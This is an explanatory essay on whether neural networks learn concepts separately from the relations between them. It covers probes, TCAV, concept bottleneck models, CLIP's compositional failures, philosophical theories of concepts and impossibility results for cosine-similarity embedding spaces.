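# Learning concepts and learning the relations between them in neural networks

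## Concepts, relations and how both are looked for in a network

A neural network that classifies images can learn to detect the things in an image without learning how they are related. For example, a network might sort microscope images of tissue into healthy and diseased, where the diagnosis depends on whether a cell of type A lies next to a cell of type B. Two samples may each contain both types, with the cells touching in one sample and far apart in the other. If the network's final step receives only "type A present, type B present", the network must give both samples the same diagnosis, however accurately it detects each type. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) use a case of this kind in *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* to motivate CoReX, their method for explaining an image classifier through concepts and relations together.

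Conversely, a network may link two internal features correctly, so that one reliably accompanies the other, even if nobody can say what either feature represents. Researchers therefore need separate tests for concepts and relations, because evidence that a network has acquired some concepts does not show that it has acquired the right relations among them.

### What a concept is

A concept is a property or a kind of thing that people can name and apply to cases, such as "striped" or "lung lesion". Philosophers, following Gottlob Frege, distinguish a concept's extension from its intension. The extension of "cat" is the collection of all cats, and its intension is its meaning, which includes what follows from something being a cat.

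Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, applies this distinction to neural networks. He treats a concept as an ability, which is an undemanding view of what having a concept requires, a question that has long been disputed. People train a network on part of an extension, such as a few thousand labelled cats. If the network's internal patterns then separate cats from everything else, it has the extension. To have the meaning, it must also represent some of the inferences, such as that a cat is an animal, has a head and four legs, and usually has fur. On this view, some relations to other concepts are part of the concept itself, so learning concepts and learning relations are less separate than the tissue example suggests.

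A set of examples never fully determines what a concept means. Räz imagines a network that responds to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an aeroplane. In ordinary photographs of aeroplanes, both descriptions pick out the same part of the image, so the photographs alone cannot show which one the network responds to. This problem recurs below because most tools for finding a concept in a network define the concept by a set of examples.

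### Kinds of relation

Researchers use "relation between concepts" for several quite different things, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

Co-occurrence is the simplest relation, since it only takes counting. For example, birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails, and patients with lung lesions tend to be on support devices (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024, *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*).

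Spatial arrangement concerns particular things in a particular image, such as a cup being on a table or a spout being to the right of a handle. A model could learn exactly how often cups and tables appear together and still carry no information about which is on top in a given image.

Class membership and exclusion concern what a thing can be. Class membership means, for example, that every teapot is a piece of crockery and that Japanese teapots are a kind of teapot. An example of exclusion is that a bird with a black body does not have a white one.

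Causation is the relation people most often confuse with co-occurrence. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, imagine that swelling is highly correlated with the severity of knee osteoarthritis. A model could then predict arthritis well from swelling, even though causing swelling in a healthy patient would not give them arthritis.

Finally, factual relations link one named thing to another by a type of fact. For example, "capital of" links Paris to France and Tokyo to Japan. Most work on these relations concerns language models.

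Some of these relations have a direction, so swapping their two terms changes the meaning. "The cup is on the table" describes a different scene from "the table is on the cup", and order also matters for cause, class membership and "capital of". Co-occurrence, exclusion and "next to" mean the same thing in either order. A popular test swaps the two terms and checks whether the model's response changes. This test cannot work for the tissue classifier, because the relation that matters there is "next to".

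### What counts as correct

Relational correctness is agreement between the relations a model represents or uses and a stated reference, which may be the data, expert knowledge or the world.

Raman and colleagues use the training data to measure how close concepts are to each other. They give each concept a list with one entry per training image, which is one if the concept is present in that image and zero if it isn't. If "grey wings" has the list 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and "grey tail" has 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, the two differ in one place out of five and count as close. They then check whether a model's representations of the concepts show the same pattern of closeness. A weakness of this measure, at least with straight-line distance, the example they give, is that two rare concepts also count as close even if they never occur together, because both lists are mostly zeros.

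Radiologists supplied the reference labels in the knee x-ray data that Koh and colleagues use. They graded each image for joint-space narrowing, bone spurs and similar signs, which doctors also use to grade the disease. For bird photographs, the team had noisier labels and settled them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". The vote makes the labels more reliable for crows in general but can make them wrong for the individual crow in a photograph.

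The references can conflict. Raman and colleagues use a set of handwritten digits in which each digit always appears in its own colour. The digit 2 and its colour are therefore perfectly correlated in the data, though they are unrelated in the world. A model that links them is correct by the first standard and wrong by the second. The same problem arises, less obviously, with lung lesions and support devices. The relation between them may be real among the patients on record but reflect who receives which treatment, and it would be a poor guide to what a lesion is. Labels also contain errors. The chest x-ray labels in that study, for example, depend on what somebody wrote in the medical notes.

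### Relations among concepts and relations to the answer

Many explanation methods measure how a concept affects a model's answer, for example whether stripes raise the score for zebra. Readers can easily mistake the results for evidence about how concepts relate to each other, such as whether striped animals tend to have hooves.

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) includes a toy dataset in which the right answer is "yes" exactly when one of two concepts is present and the other is absent. Even if the two concepts are unrelated, the effect of each on the answer depends entirely on the other. Scoring each concept separately would miss this dependence.

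The model's answer is also distinct from the condition it describes. Koh and colleagues stress that when they change a concept, they change its predicted value inside the model. This shows how the model's prediction depends on that value, but not whether changing the patient's knee would change the patient's disease, which is a medical question.

### Activations, probes and concept vectors

Each layer of a neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers called activations. A layer with *m* neurons produces *m* numbers, so each input corresponds to a point in an *m*-dimensional space. A concept vector is a direction or point in that space that researchers take to represent one concept.

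A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether it can read some piece of information from them. The network itself stays frozen. A common choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. If the probe does well on inputs it did not see in training, the information is decodable.

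A probe can be trained to detect a relation. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, train one to predict a spatial word such as "on" from a network's activations for a caption. They put all captions for an image in either the training set or the test set, so the probe is never tested on an image it was trained on. They also train the same classifier on word counts. Without that comparison, a good result would be hard to interpret, because a classifier could detect "on" from the caption's words alone.

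Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) goes further than probing by measuring how much a concept matters to a network's predictions, such as how much stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

1. Someone collects images that show the concept, say striped things, and a set of random images. A few dozen can be enough.
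2. The network processes both sets, and the researcher records the activations in one chosen layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations, which amounts to placing a flat boundary between them. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side.
4. For each zebra photograph *x*, the researcher works out what happens to the network's zebra score *h* if the activations *f*(*x*) move a tiny step along *v*. This is the directional derivative, S(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*.
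5. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S(*x*) is positive.

If 80 photographs out of 100 give a positive value, the score is 0.8. Only the sign counts, so a very small effect changes the score as much as a large one.

Any two sets of images yield a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless vectors by repeating the training many times, typically 500, with new random images each time. They accept a concept only if the resulting scores differ significantly from 0.5.

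A TCAV score relates a concept to an answer. To study relations among concepts, researchers compare the concept vectors with one another. Raman and colleagues check which vectors are closest together, reasoning that "yellow head" should be closer to "yellow neck" than to "green tail". However, nearness does not identify the relation. Kim and colleagues note that the vectors for "brown hair" and "black hair" are often far from perpendicular. These are concepts of the same kind, but on most heads one also rules out the other. Researchers would need further evidence to interpret such geometry as "goes with", "resembles" or "excludes".

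### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has the concepts built in, whereas probes and TCAV examine a network after training. In Koh and colleagues' design, one part of the network, *g*, takes the input *x* and predicts a list of named concepts, and a second part, *f*, predicts the answer from that list alone, so the output is *f*(*g*(*x*)). For knee x-rays, the list has ten entries, including joint-space narrowing and bone spurs, and the answer is a four-level severity grade. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes the same design for melanoma, with one detector per concept (streaks in a skin lesion, for example) and a front-end model that turns the detectors' outputs into a diagnosis.

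There are three ways to train *g* and *f*. In independent training, *f* learns from the true concept labels, although it will later receive predicted ones. In sequential training, *g* is trained first and *f* then learns from its predictions. Joint training fits both at once, minimising the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer is not trained to match the concept labels.

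The attraction of the design is that a person can correct the concepts the model predicts, which is called a concept intervention. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can correct that entry and have the model predict the grade again. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) defines this formally. The true values replace the predicted ones for a chosen set of concepts, every other concept keeps its predicted value, and *f* runs on the mixed list.

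That definition omits relations among the concepts. If an expert corrects "white body" from absent to present, the prediction for "black body" does not change, and the model may then classify a bird marked as both. The second stage can also fail to capture these relations. In Koh and colleagues' bird model, *f* is a single linear layer, so each concept contributes to a species' score independently of the others. Such a layer cannot represent "present, but only if the other is absent". Their x-ray model uses a small three-layer network for *f*, which can combine concepts.

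A single number per concept also carries little information, and the answer may suffer when the list of concepts is incomplete. The concept embedding model of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead computes two vectors for each concept from the input, *c*⁺ for the case that the concept is present and *c*⁻ for the case that it is absent. The model also predicts a probability *p* that the concept is present and passes the mixture *p c*⁺ + (1 − *p*) *c*⁻ to the second stage. If *p* is 0.1 but an expert knows that the concept is present, the expert can intervene by setting *p* to 1, which replaces the mixture of one tenth *c*⁺ and nine tenths *c*⁻ with pure *c*⁺. Training includes random interventions of this sort so that the second stage learns to respond to them.

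Both vectors vary from image to image, so they can carry much more information than whether the concept is present. This extra information is called leakage. It can also occur in an ordinary bottleneck, where the difference between predicted values of 0.71 and 0.73 might encode something about the answer. The variation is also a practical problem for studying relations, because comparing concepts requires one fixed vector for each. Raman and colleagues obtain this vector by averaging a concept's vectors over all the training images that contain it.

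### Vision-language encoders

Much of the evidence on spatial relations comes from vision-language encoders, which turn an image and a caption into vectors and score how well the two match. The best known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

CLIP has one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. For each batch of *N* image-text pairs, it scores every image against every text, which gives *N* × *N* scores. Training adjusts the weights to raise the scores of the *N* true pairs and lower those of the *N*² − *N* false ones. The score is the inner product of the two vectors after each is scaled to length one. This is their cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them. Radford and colleagues used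 a batch size of 32,768, so each batch contains over a billion pairings. The objective rewards whatever distinguishes the right caption from the others in the batch, and has no separate term for objects or relations.

Inside the text encoder, every word or piece of a word has its own vector. These vectors must be reduced to one before the caption can be compared with the image, a step called pooling. The final score cannot depend on any information lost in this step. CLIP's text encoder uses the vector at a special marker that ends the text, because earlier layers can gather information from the whole caption there. *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) describes a similar method for images, in which an extra "class" position summarizes the picture. Another option is to average all the vectors.

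The pooled vector might drop word order. A bag of words records which words occur but not their order or structure. "The horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" have the same bag, which contains "the" twice and "horse", "is", "eating" and "grass" once each. Averaging fixed word vectors would produce such a bag. In CLIP, each word's vector reflects its position and the words before it, so the pooled vector could preserve who is eating whom, but only testing can show whether it does.

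The usual test is a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the relation under test. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) show a model an image with two captions like those about the horse and check which caption scores higher. Both captions contain the same words, so a bag of words can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right. Garg and Shani's main test instead replaces a word, such as "on" with "beneath". A bag of words does register that change, so it is a useful baseline for testing whether the encoder keeps as much of the relation as a word count does. Garg and Shani edit only the caption, so correctness in their test means agreement with the text, even though the edited caption is usually false of the image.

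### Decodable and used

A model uses information if its output depends on it, and information that can be decoded from a model isn't necessarily used. Koh and colleagues describe a model in which a shared network feeds two separate outputs, one for the concepts and one for the answer. Even if the concept output is very accurate, overwriting it doesn't change the answer, because no path leads from one output to the other. Overwriting a probe's output wouldn't change the answer either, because researchers attach the probe after training and nothing in the network depends on what it computes.

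Showing that a network uses a piece of information requires changing that information and observing the output. A concept intervention does this in a bottleneck model, where the answer is computed only from the concepts. If a side channel also passes the raw input to the output, correcting a concept may change the prediction, but the side channel still carries the uncorrected evidence. TCAV takes a tiny step along the concept vector inside an ordinary network, so it comes closer to showing use than a probe does. How much this shows depends on the vector. If most of the images with lung lesions also show support devices, a classifier trained to separate these images from random ones may pick up the devices, and the step then changes both concepts at once.

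A probe's failure is also only limited evidence that a network lacks the information. Linear probes and TCAV find only what a flat boundary can separate, as Räz points out for TCAV, and the network might hold the information in another form.

The same caution applies to relations. Even if a probe can detect from the tissue classifier's activations whether the two types of cell touch, the classifier could still be basing its diagnosis on how many cells of each type there are. Testing this would require comparing its diagnoses on pairs of images that show the same cells, with the two types touching in one image and apart in the other.

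## Can concepts and relations be learned separately?

A network can detect two concepts accurately and still get the relation between them wrong, and simple arithmetic can prove this. It is harder to settle whether such a network has learned the right concepts, because philosophers disagree about how much a concept depends on its relations to others. If the link to "animal" is part of the concept "cat", a network without that link has a different concept that happens to pick out cats. Otherwise, the network has the concept "cat" but lacks a fact about cats.

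### Räz's argument from emergent concepts

Räz argues that networks learn relations between concepts, and that researchers often can't tell which concepts those are. His main example comes from David Bau and colleagues, who studied a network that classifies scenes such as airfields and hangars. Their method, network dissection, takes one unit of the network and finds the image regions where it is most active. It then compares those regions with regions that a separate segmentation program has labeled with the names of things. For one unit, the best match was "airplane".

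The argument runs as follows.

1. The scene classes did not include aeroplanes, yet the network developed a unit that responds to them. Räz calls such concepts emergent.
2. An emergent concept can help with several classes at once, as fur and paws help in recognising both cats and dogs.
3. A concept that bears on several classes stands in inferential relations to them. An aeroplane in the picture counts in favour of "hangar" and also of "airfield". These relations are non-trivial, because they involve a concept that nobody supplied as a class.
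4. Meaning includes inferential relations, so the network has acquired some of the meaning of its concepts as well as their extensions.
5. However, all of this assumes that the unit responds to aeroplanes as such. The evidence for that is a set of image regions, and several meanings fit any such set.

Steps 3 and 4 connect the concept "aeroplane" to the network's answer, "hangar", but they don't show whether the network connects aeroplanes with other concepts, such as wings or runways. Räz also mentions a case that comes closer to a relation among concepts. Chris Olah and colleagues described a car detector that a network assembles from detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. This relates parts to a whole, although the description again depends on people having identified the parts correctly.

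Räz draws on two older arguments to support step 5. One is Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument about scientific explanation. The best available hypothesis may be false, because the true one may not be among those available. The segmentation program has a fixed list of names. If the list contains "airplane" but no entry for shiny tubes with horizontal bars, network dissection will return "airplane" whichever of the two the network detects.

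Letting people inspect the regions removes the fixed list, but it is open to W. V. Quine's argument that reference is indeterminate. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "rabbit parts", and pointing at more rabbits doesn't help, because every sighting of a rabbit is also a sighting of rabbit parts. In the same way, more photographs of ordinary aeroplanes won't distinguish "aeroplane" from "shiny tube".

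Other methods have versions of the same problem. Feature visualisation searches for an artificial image that activates a unit as strongly as possible, which gives the researcher one picture to interpret instead of a set of regions. The picture depends on the search settings the researcher chose, and some units produce pictures that mix apparently unrelated things, such as cats and cars. TCAV lets the researcher pick any concept but still defines it by examples.

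Räz proposes three remedies. The first is to look for the same concept with several methods that have different weaknesses. For instance, feature visualisation depends on an optimisation that could go wrong, and TCAV does not. Räz takes this practice from population biology, where its slogan is "truth is at the intersection of independent lies". Using several methods would catch errors peculiar to one of them, but it would do less about indeterminacy. A person still has to name the picture that feature visualisation produces or choose the examples for TCAV, and both methods could return "aeroplane" for a unit that responds to tubes.

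Synthetic data address that weakness more directly. Räz suggests building datasets with labels for the intermediate concepts as well as the classes. The designer could then include barred tubes that aren't aeroplanes and see how the unit responds. Räz acknowledges that it is difficult to find a principled way to label the intermediate concepts.

Finally, Räz suggests studying a network's whole set of concepts together, which he calls its conceptual space. He illustrates this with work by Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues on colour words. Languages with more colour words divide the range of colours more finely, and changing the number of words shifts the boundaries of all of them. Räz thinks concepts in a network may similarly compete for limited room, so the way the network represents one concept would depend on which others it has learned. It would then learn concepts and some of their relations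 in a single process. He offers this only as an analogy, and colours are an unusually favourable case because they exclude one another.

### Freiesleben's two conditions

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, is more sceptical about the "airplane" unit itself. In his view, part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active when the concept is present, and if removing or altering that part changes the role the concept plays in the network's predictions. Network dissection tests only the first condition.

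Even there, Freiesleben finds the evidence weak. Bau and colleagues score a match by dividing the area shared by the unit's region and the labelled region by the total area they cover. They count a score of 0.04 as a match, which two regions of equal size reach when they share less than 8% of their area. The best examples they show score about 0.30, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. In one network, up to 37 units match "airplane". In follow-up work, removing units lowered accuracy on the affected classes by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one case.

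Freiesleben concludes that removing all 37 units would probably do little harm to the network's ability to detect aeroplanes. That inference is uncertain because, if the units largely duplicate one another, removing all of them could do great harm even though removing some would do little. Freiesleben's criticism also applies mainly to the idea that a single unit stores a concept. Räz himself notes that networks spread concepts over many units and even several layers, so a network could have learned "aeroplane" without having an aeroplane unit.

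Freiesleben finds mixed evidence that networks learn human concepts at all. Engineers routinely reuse parts of one network for a new task, which would fail if those parts responded only to accidental patterns in the original data. He also counts TCAV as evidence, but cautions that its vector for "basketball" might represent "orange" if basketballs are the only orange things among the examples.

Freiesleben's discussion of adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong, bears on relations. In a famous case, noise too faint for people to notice makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Freiesleben suggests that the network may have learned a texture that really is typical of gibbons. But it hasn't learned that shape takes priority over texture, and the animal's shape rules out a gibbon. His other example is a credit model that approves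 a loan if the applicant buys a bird. People with more pets may well repay more often, but acquiring a pet doesn't make anyone more creditworthy. The model can apply "has a pet" correctly and still be wrong about how pets relate to repayment.

Ordinary training does little to make a network get the loan case right, because it rewards accurate prediction on one dataset, where a correlation is as useful as a cause.

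### Do its relations make a concept what it is?

According to the inferential-role theories of philosophers such as Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, the inferences that lead to and from a concept determine which concept it is. On this view, a network that makes enough wrong inferences from its cat detector has a concept other than "cat", however well the detector sorts photographs.

It is unclear which inferences are "enough" for having a concept. If every inference counts, then two people who disagree about anything to do with cats have different concepts of a cat, and learning one new fact about cats changes the concept. If only some inferences count, the theory needs a principled way to separate them from the rest, and Quine argued that there is none. The theory therefore doesn't determine which relational errors would make a neural network lose a concept. Presumably a network that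 treats cats as plants has lost the concept of a cat, but one that expects every cat to have a tail still has it.

Jerry Fodor defended the opposite view, atomism. He held that most concepts people express with a single word have no internal structure, and that the concept "cat" means cat because of how it depends on cats in the world. In his view, its links to "animal" or "whiskers" are beliefs about cats, not parts of the concept. An atomist can therefore say that a network has all the right concepts but thoroughly mistaken relations between them.

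Lovering and Pavlick, in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), quote the five conditions that Fodor set for any theory of concepts in 1998:

- Concepts are mental particulars that act as causes and effects in the mind.
- They apply to things in the world.
- They are constituents of thoughts and of one another, and a complex concept gets its content from its parts.
- People learn quite a lot of them.
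- They are public, so that two people can have the very same concept.

Two of these conditions give arguments against inferential-role theories. Publicity is hard to satisfy if concepts change with beliefs. The condition about parts is also hard to satisfy, because the inferences people draw from a compound concept don't always follow from those they draw from its parts. In Fodor's example, people expect a pet fish to be small and to live in a bowl, but they don't expect this of pets or fish in general. If those expectations belonged to the concept "pet fish", it would contain something that neither "pet" nor "fish" supplied.

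Defenders of inferential roles can reply that Räz's aeroplane case is a problem for atomists. In the photographs, the unit's activity depends equally on aeroplanes and on shiny tubes, so this dependence doesn't settle which of the two the unit represents. An atomist has to look at how the unit would respond in other cases, such as a tube that isn't an aeroplane. An inferentialist can also look at whether the network goes on to treat the thing as a vehicle or as something that flies.

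Florian Boge, as Freiesleben reports, takes an intermediate position, arguing that networks develop "functional concept proxies". These play the inferential role of a concept in certain contexts but capture neither its meaning nor its relations to other concepts. For example, a proxy for "aeroplane" could support the right conclusions about hangars but fail in all other contexts.

No experiment on a network could decide between the two theories, because they describe the same result in different words. An atomist would say that a network has the correct concept but false beliefs about it, while an inferentialist would say that the same network has the wrong concept. The choice of theory still affects what evidence is sufficient to show that a network has a concept. High accuracy on varied images might satisfy an atomist that a network has the concept "cat", but an inferentialist would also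 require tests of how the network uses the concept. Both would have to test the relations to find out whether the network had learned them.

### Unit tests for concepts

Lovering and Pavlick turned parts of Fodor's list of conditions into tests that a network can pass or fail, like the unit tests programmers write for software. They argue that much of what they test would matter on other theories too, and they don't claim that Fodor was right. They left out the condition about learning because few people would dispute that trained networks meet it.

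Their synthetic images show groups of shapes that vary in layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and outline (clean or fuzzy). Each of the 18 combinations has a nonsense name, so that "dax" means clean ovals in a horizontal layout. The team tested five networks. Three were pretrained on large image collections, one on ImageNet and two as image encoders for CLIP. The other two were trained only on the synthetic images. For each network, the team trained a linear classifier to assign the nonsense names from the output vector, and used linear probes to test for the component concepts in the same vector.

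| Test | What a network must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Change its label when the relevant feature of the image changes, with sizes and positions held fixed | Passed, with about 98% accuracy |
| Types | Represent "vertical" in the same way for ovals, rectangles and polygons, so that one probe finds it in new combinations | Mostly passed, with about 75% accuracy in the harder version |
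| Modularity | Lose "layout" when researchers erase it from the vector, and keep "shape" and "outline" | Largely passed |
| Causation | Stop distinguishing names that differ only in layout once researchers have erased "layout" | All five networks failed |

In a harder version of the grounding test, the team gave each class its own colour in 99% of the training images, then broke that link in the test images. The pretrained networks still named about 75% of the test images correctly, compared with 5.6% for guessing. In the harder version of the test for types, the team trained each probe on a single combination per concept, so that, for example, every vertical layout it learned from might consist of clean ovals.

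The failure on causation is the most informative result. After the erasure, the probe could no longer decode "horizontal" from the vector, but the classifier still distinguished "dax" from "slup", which differ only in layout. The classifier must therefore have relied on a different part of the vector from the one the probe used.

Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may represent "horizontal oval" as a separate symbol, alongside "horizontal" and "oval", and use only the combined symbol for naming. The erasure could also be incomplete, since it removes only one direction from the vector and may leave other traces of the concept. When the team removed more directions, performance got worse for all the concepts, including those they wanted to keep.

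They also looked for signs that networks build the combined concept from its parts layer by layer. As expected, probes could read the parts in earlier layers than the combinations. But on individual images, mistakes about the parts mostly did not match mistakes about the names until the final layer. The team considers this inconclusive.

These tests provide little evidence about whether networks can learn relations. All 18 combinations occur equally often, so there is no relation between layout and shape for a network to learn. The combinations are also conjunctions, so order doesn't matter, and "oval and horizontal" means the same as "horizontal and oval". Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that they did not address structures in which order matters. Their results are good evidence that a network can represent several concepts in separable form, but they don't show whether it could use the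 same concepts to represent that one thing is above another.

### What accurate detectors leave open

The accuracy of two detectors only loosely limits how their outputs relate. Suppose every case contains exactly one of two concepts, A or B, and each occurs in half the cases. One detector reports whether A is present, the other whether B is, and each is right 90% of the time, so each makes ten mistakes in 100 cases. How often their outputs break the rule "exactly one of A and B" depends on how many of those mistakes they make in the same cases.

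| How the mistakes fall in 100 cases | Exactly one reported | Both reported | Neither reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors are wrong in the same ten cases | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistakes are independent (on average) | 82 | 9 | 9 |
| All mistakes are false positives | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| All mistakes are false negatives | 80 | 0 | 20 |

In the first row, the B detector wrongly reports a B whenever the A detector misses an A. The output is false but still names exactly one concept, so the model never breaks the rule. In the third row, A is absent only in the 50 B cases, so the A detector's ten false positives all fall there. Likewise, the B detector's ten false positives all fall among the 50 A cases. No case contains both kinds of mistake, so the model reports A and B together in 20 cases out of 100.

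More generally, the exclusion rule breaks exactly when one detector is wrong and the other is right. If the detectors have error rates *a* and *b*, and both are wrong in a share *q* of cases, the rule breaks in a share *a* + *b* − 2*q*. With both error rates at 0.1, this share can be anything from 0 to 0.2. The accuracies usually reported for each concept don't include *q*, so readers can't tell from them whether a model always satisfies the rule or breaks it in a fifth of cases.

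Errors that respect the relation can be less safe than errors that break it, because they are harder to detect. If all 20 mistakes are false positives, each one produces an impossible output, and a simple consistency check would catch them all. The same check would catch none of them if both detectors made their mistakes on the same inputs. Two detectors that are wrong every time never break the rule, so a model can satisfy a relation perfectly while getting both concepts wrong.

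Better detectors would close this gap for exclusion and co-occurrence, which depend only on which concepts are present, because the outputs of error-free detectors must follow the same pattern as the data. But even error-free detectors can miss spatial relations. As in the tissue example, perfect detectors for "dog" and "sofa" give the same output whether the dog is to the left or right of the sofa.

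Adding "left of" to the list of concepts doesn't help, since something is to the left of something else in both pictures. The list would need separate entries for "dog left of sofa" and "sofa left of dog". With 100 kinds of object, this one relation would need 9,900 entries, each of which the model would have to learn from examples. A model that represents the relation separately from the objects wouldn't have to learn each combination.

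### Why a sum of word vectors loses the arrangement

The same loss can occur when a model compares whole captions with images. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, describe an image search for a dog to the left of a sofa that returns dogs and sofas in either arrangement. A simple model of the text encoder would produce this behaviour. Suppose that each word has one fixed vector and that the caption's vector is their sum:

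**v**(dog) + **v**(left of) + **v**(sofa) = **v**(sofa) + **v**(left of) + **v**(dog)

Adding the word vectors in a different order gives the same sum, so the two captions have identical vectors. Any image must therefore score the same with both, whatever the image encoder does. Dividing the sum by the number of words, scaling it to length one, or improving the vectors for "dog" and "sofa" would still leave the two captions with identical vectors.

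The two sums are the same because each word has the same vector in every role. They would differ if "dog" had one vector for the thing on the left and another for the thing on the right. CLIP's word vectors do depend on position, so the argument shows that a purely additive encoder must fail, but not that CLIP is one. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou cite earlier work reporting that models trained like CLIP combine concepts almost additively.

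CLIP's training gives some reason to expect that it can learn concepts without learning the relations between them. If only one caption in a batch mentions both a dog and a sofa, the model can match it to its image by knowing those two words. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that batches rarely contain captions similar enough to penalize a model that treats a caption as a bag of words, ignoring how the words are related. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that a bag-of-words strategy can be enough to reach a low training loss.

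Ignoring order can add very little to the training loss. For each image, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct caption. If the batch also contains the reversed caption, an additive model gives both the same score, so the correct one gets a probability of at most one half, and the loss for that image is at least 0.69. If this happens to one image in a thousand, the ambiguity may add as little as 0.0007 to the average loss, so training would do very little to remove it.

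An additive representation also has an advantage. A model with good vectors for "dog" and "chair" can add them to match a picture of a dog and a chair, even if the two never appeared together in its training data. This is the right behaviour for much of what people search for.

*Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (2025) treats the problem more formally, calling it "composition nonidentifiability". According to its analysis, "pseudo-optimal" solutions that don't capture how concepts combine can score as well on CLIP's training objective as a solution that does. Training may arrive at the better solution, but a good score on the objective is no evidence that it has. *CompoSET* (2026), a benchmark that pairs images with captions that differ by a single edit, reports that CLIP-style encoders score at or below chance.

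### Impossibility results for joint embedding spaces

Better data might overcome the obstacle posed by the training objective, but two theoretical papers argue for a deeper limit. They conclude that no encoder that compares images and captions by cosine similarity in a shared space could do everything people want of it.

In *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning*, Brody (2023) considers logical combinations such as "a cat or a dog". He requires a caption's cosine similarity with an image to be exactly 1 if the caption is true and exactly −1 if it is false, and he assumes that every basic description is true of some images and false of others. These conditions lead to a contradiction. The caption "a cat or a dog" is true of both a cat photograph and a dog photograph, so the vectors for the caption and the two photographs must all point in the same direction. The caption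 "a dog" is true of the dog photograph, so its vector must point in that direction too. But "a dog" is false of the cat photograph, so its vector must also point in the opposite direction.

These requirements are very strict, and Brody does not settle what happens if true captions only need a similarity close to 1. A short calculation partly extends his result. Suppose true captions lie within an angle θ of the image and false ones within θ of the opposite direction. The cat photograph is then at most θ from "a cat or a dog", which is at most θ from the dog photograph, which is at most θ from "a dog". That puts the cat photograph within 3θ of "a dog", although the two should be at least 180° − θ apart. Both can hold only if θ is 45° or more, so the contradiction remains for any required similarity above about 0.71. The contradiction disappears if the right caption only has to score higher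 than the wrong ones, which is enough for CLIP to choose between captions.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, use weaker requirements of that comparative kind and reach a broader conclusion. They claim in the abstract that no CLIP-like space can correctly do any two of the following: represent basic content, bind attributes to objects, represent spatial relations, and represent negation. Their proofs cover only the pairs that include basic content, which they argue conflicts with each of the other three.

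They examine attribute binding in the most detail. Binding means matching each attribute to the right object, which is how a red car with a black ball is distinguished from a black car with a red ball.

1. Every image and caption is a vector of length one, and the encoders can place it wherever is best.
2. The vector for an image of two objects should be as similar as possible to the vectors of those objects and as dissimilar as possible to those of all other objects. If the vectors of all the objects roughly cancel out when added together, the best position is the sum of the two objects' vectors, scaled to length one.
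3. An image of a red car should stay close to "car" and shift towards the caption "red". Kang and colleagues write it as (1 − δ)**car** + *p***red**, where δ is small. They choose objects that are equally close to each colour, so the same *p* applies to the ball, and black has its own weight *q*.
4. Adding the red car and the black ball gives (1 − δ)(**car** + **ball**) + *p***red** + *q***black**, before scaling. The black car and the red ball add up to exactly the same thing.

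The two scenes therefore have the same vector, so no way of scoring that vector could distinguish them. The team's simulations indicate that adding random noise to the vectors doesn't change this.

The result depends mostly on step 2. The basic requirement is only that an image of a dog and a sofa score higher with "dog" than with "cat". Many vectors satisfy this, and the proof selects the one that maximises similarity to single-object captions. That calculation uses no captions about arrangement, so it is unsurprising that the resulting vector contains no information about it.

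A small example shows this dependence. Let "dog", "sofa" and "cat" each have their own axis, and add a fourth axis for the arrangement. Give both the image and the caption for "dog left of sofa" the vector (2/3, 2/3, 0, 1/3), and give the reversed caption (2/3, 2/3, 0, −1/3). All of these vectors have length one. The image scores 2/3 with "dog", 2/3 with "sofa" and 0 with "cat", so the model identifies the objects correctly. It also gets the relation right, because the image scores 1 with the correct caption and only 7/9 with the reversed one. Without the fourth axis, the image vector would be the sum of "dog" and "sofa" scaled to length one, and its score with "dog" would rise slightly, from 0.67 to 0.71. An objective that counts only objects will therefore remove the fourth axis, but one that also counts arrangements can favor keeping it.

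The example shows that unit vectors and cosine similarity don't by themselves rule out representing both objects and their arrangement, but it covers only one pair of objects. A separate axis for every pair among 100 objects would take 4,950 axes, so a practical encoder would have to share axes between pairs. The example doesn't show how well that could work.

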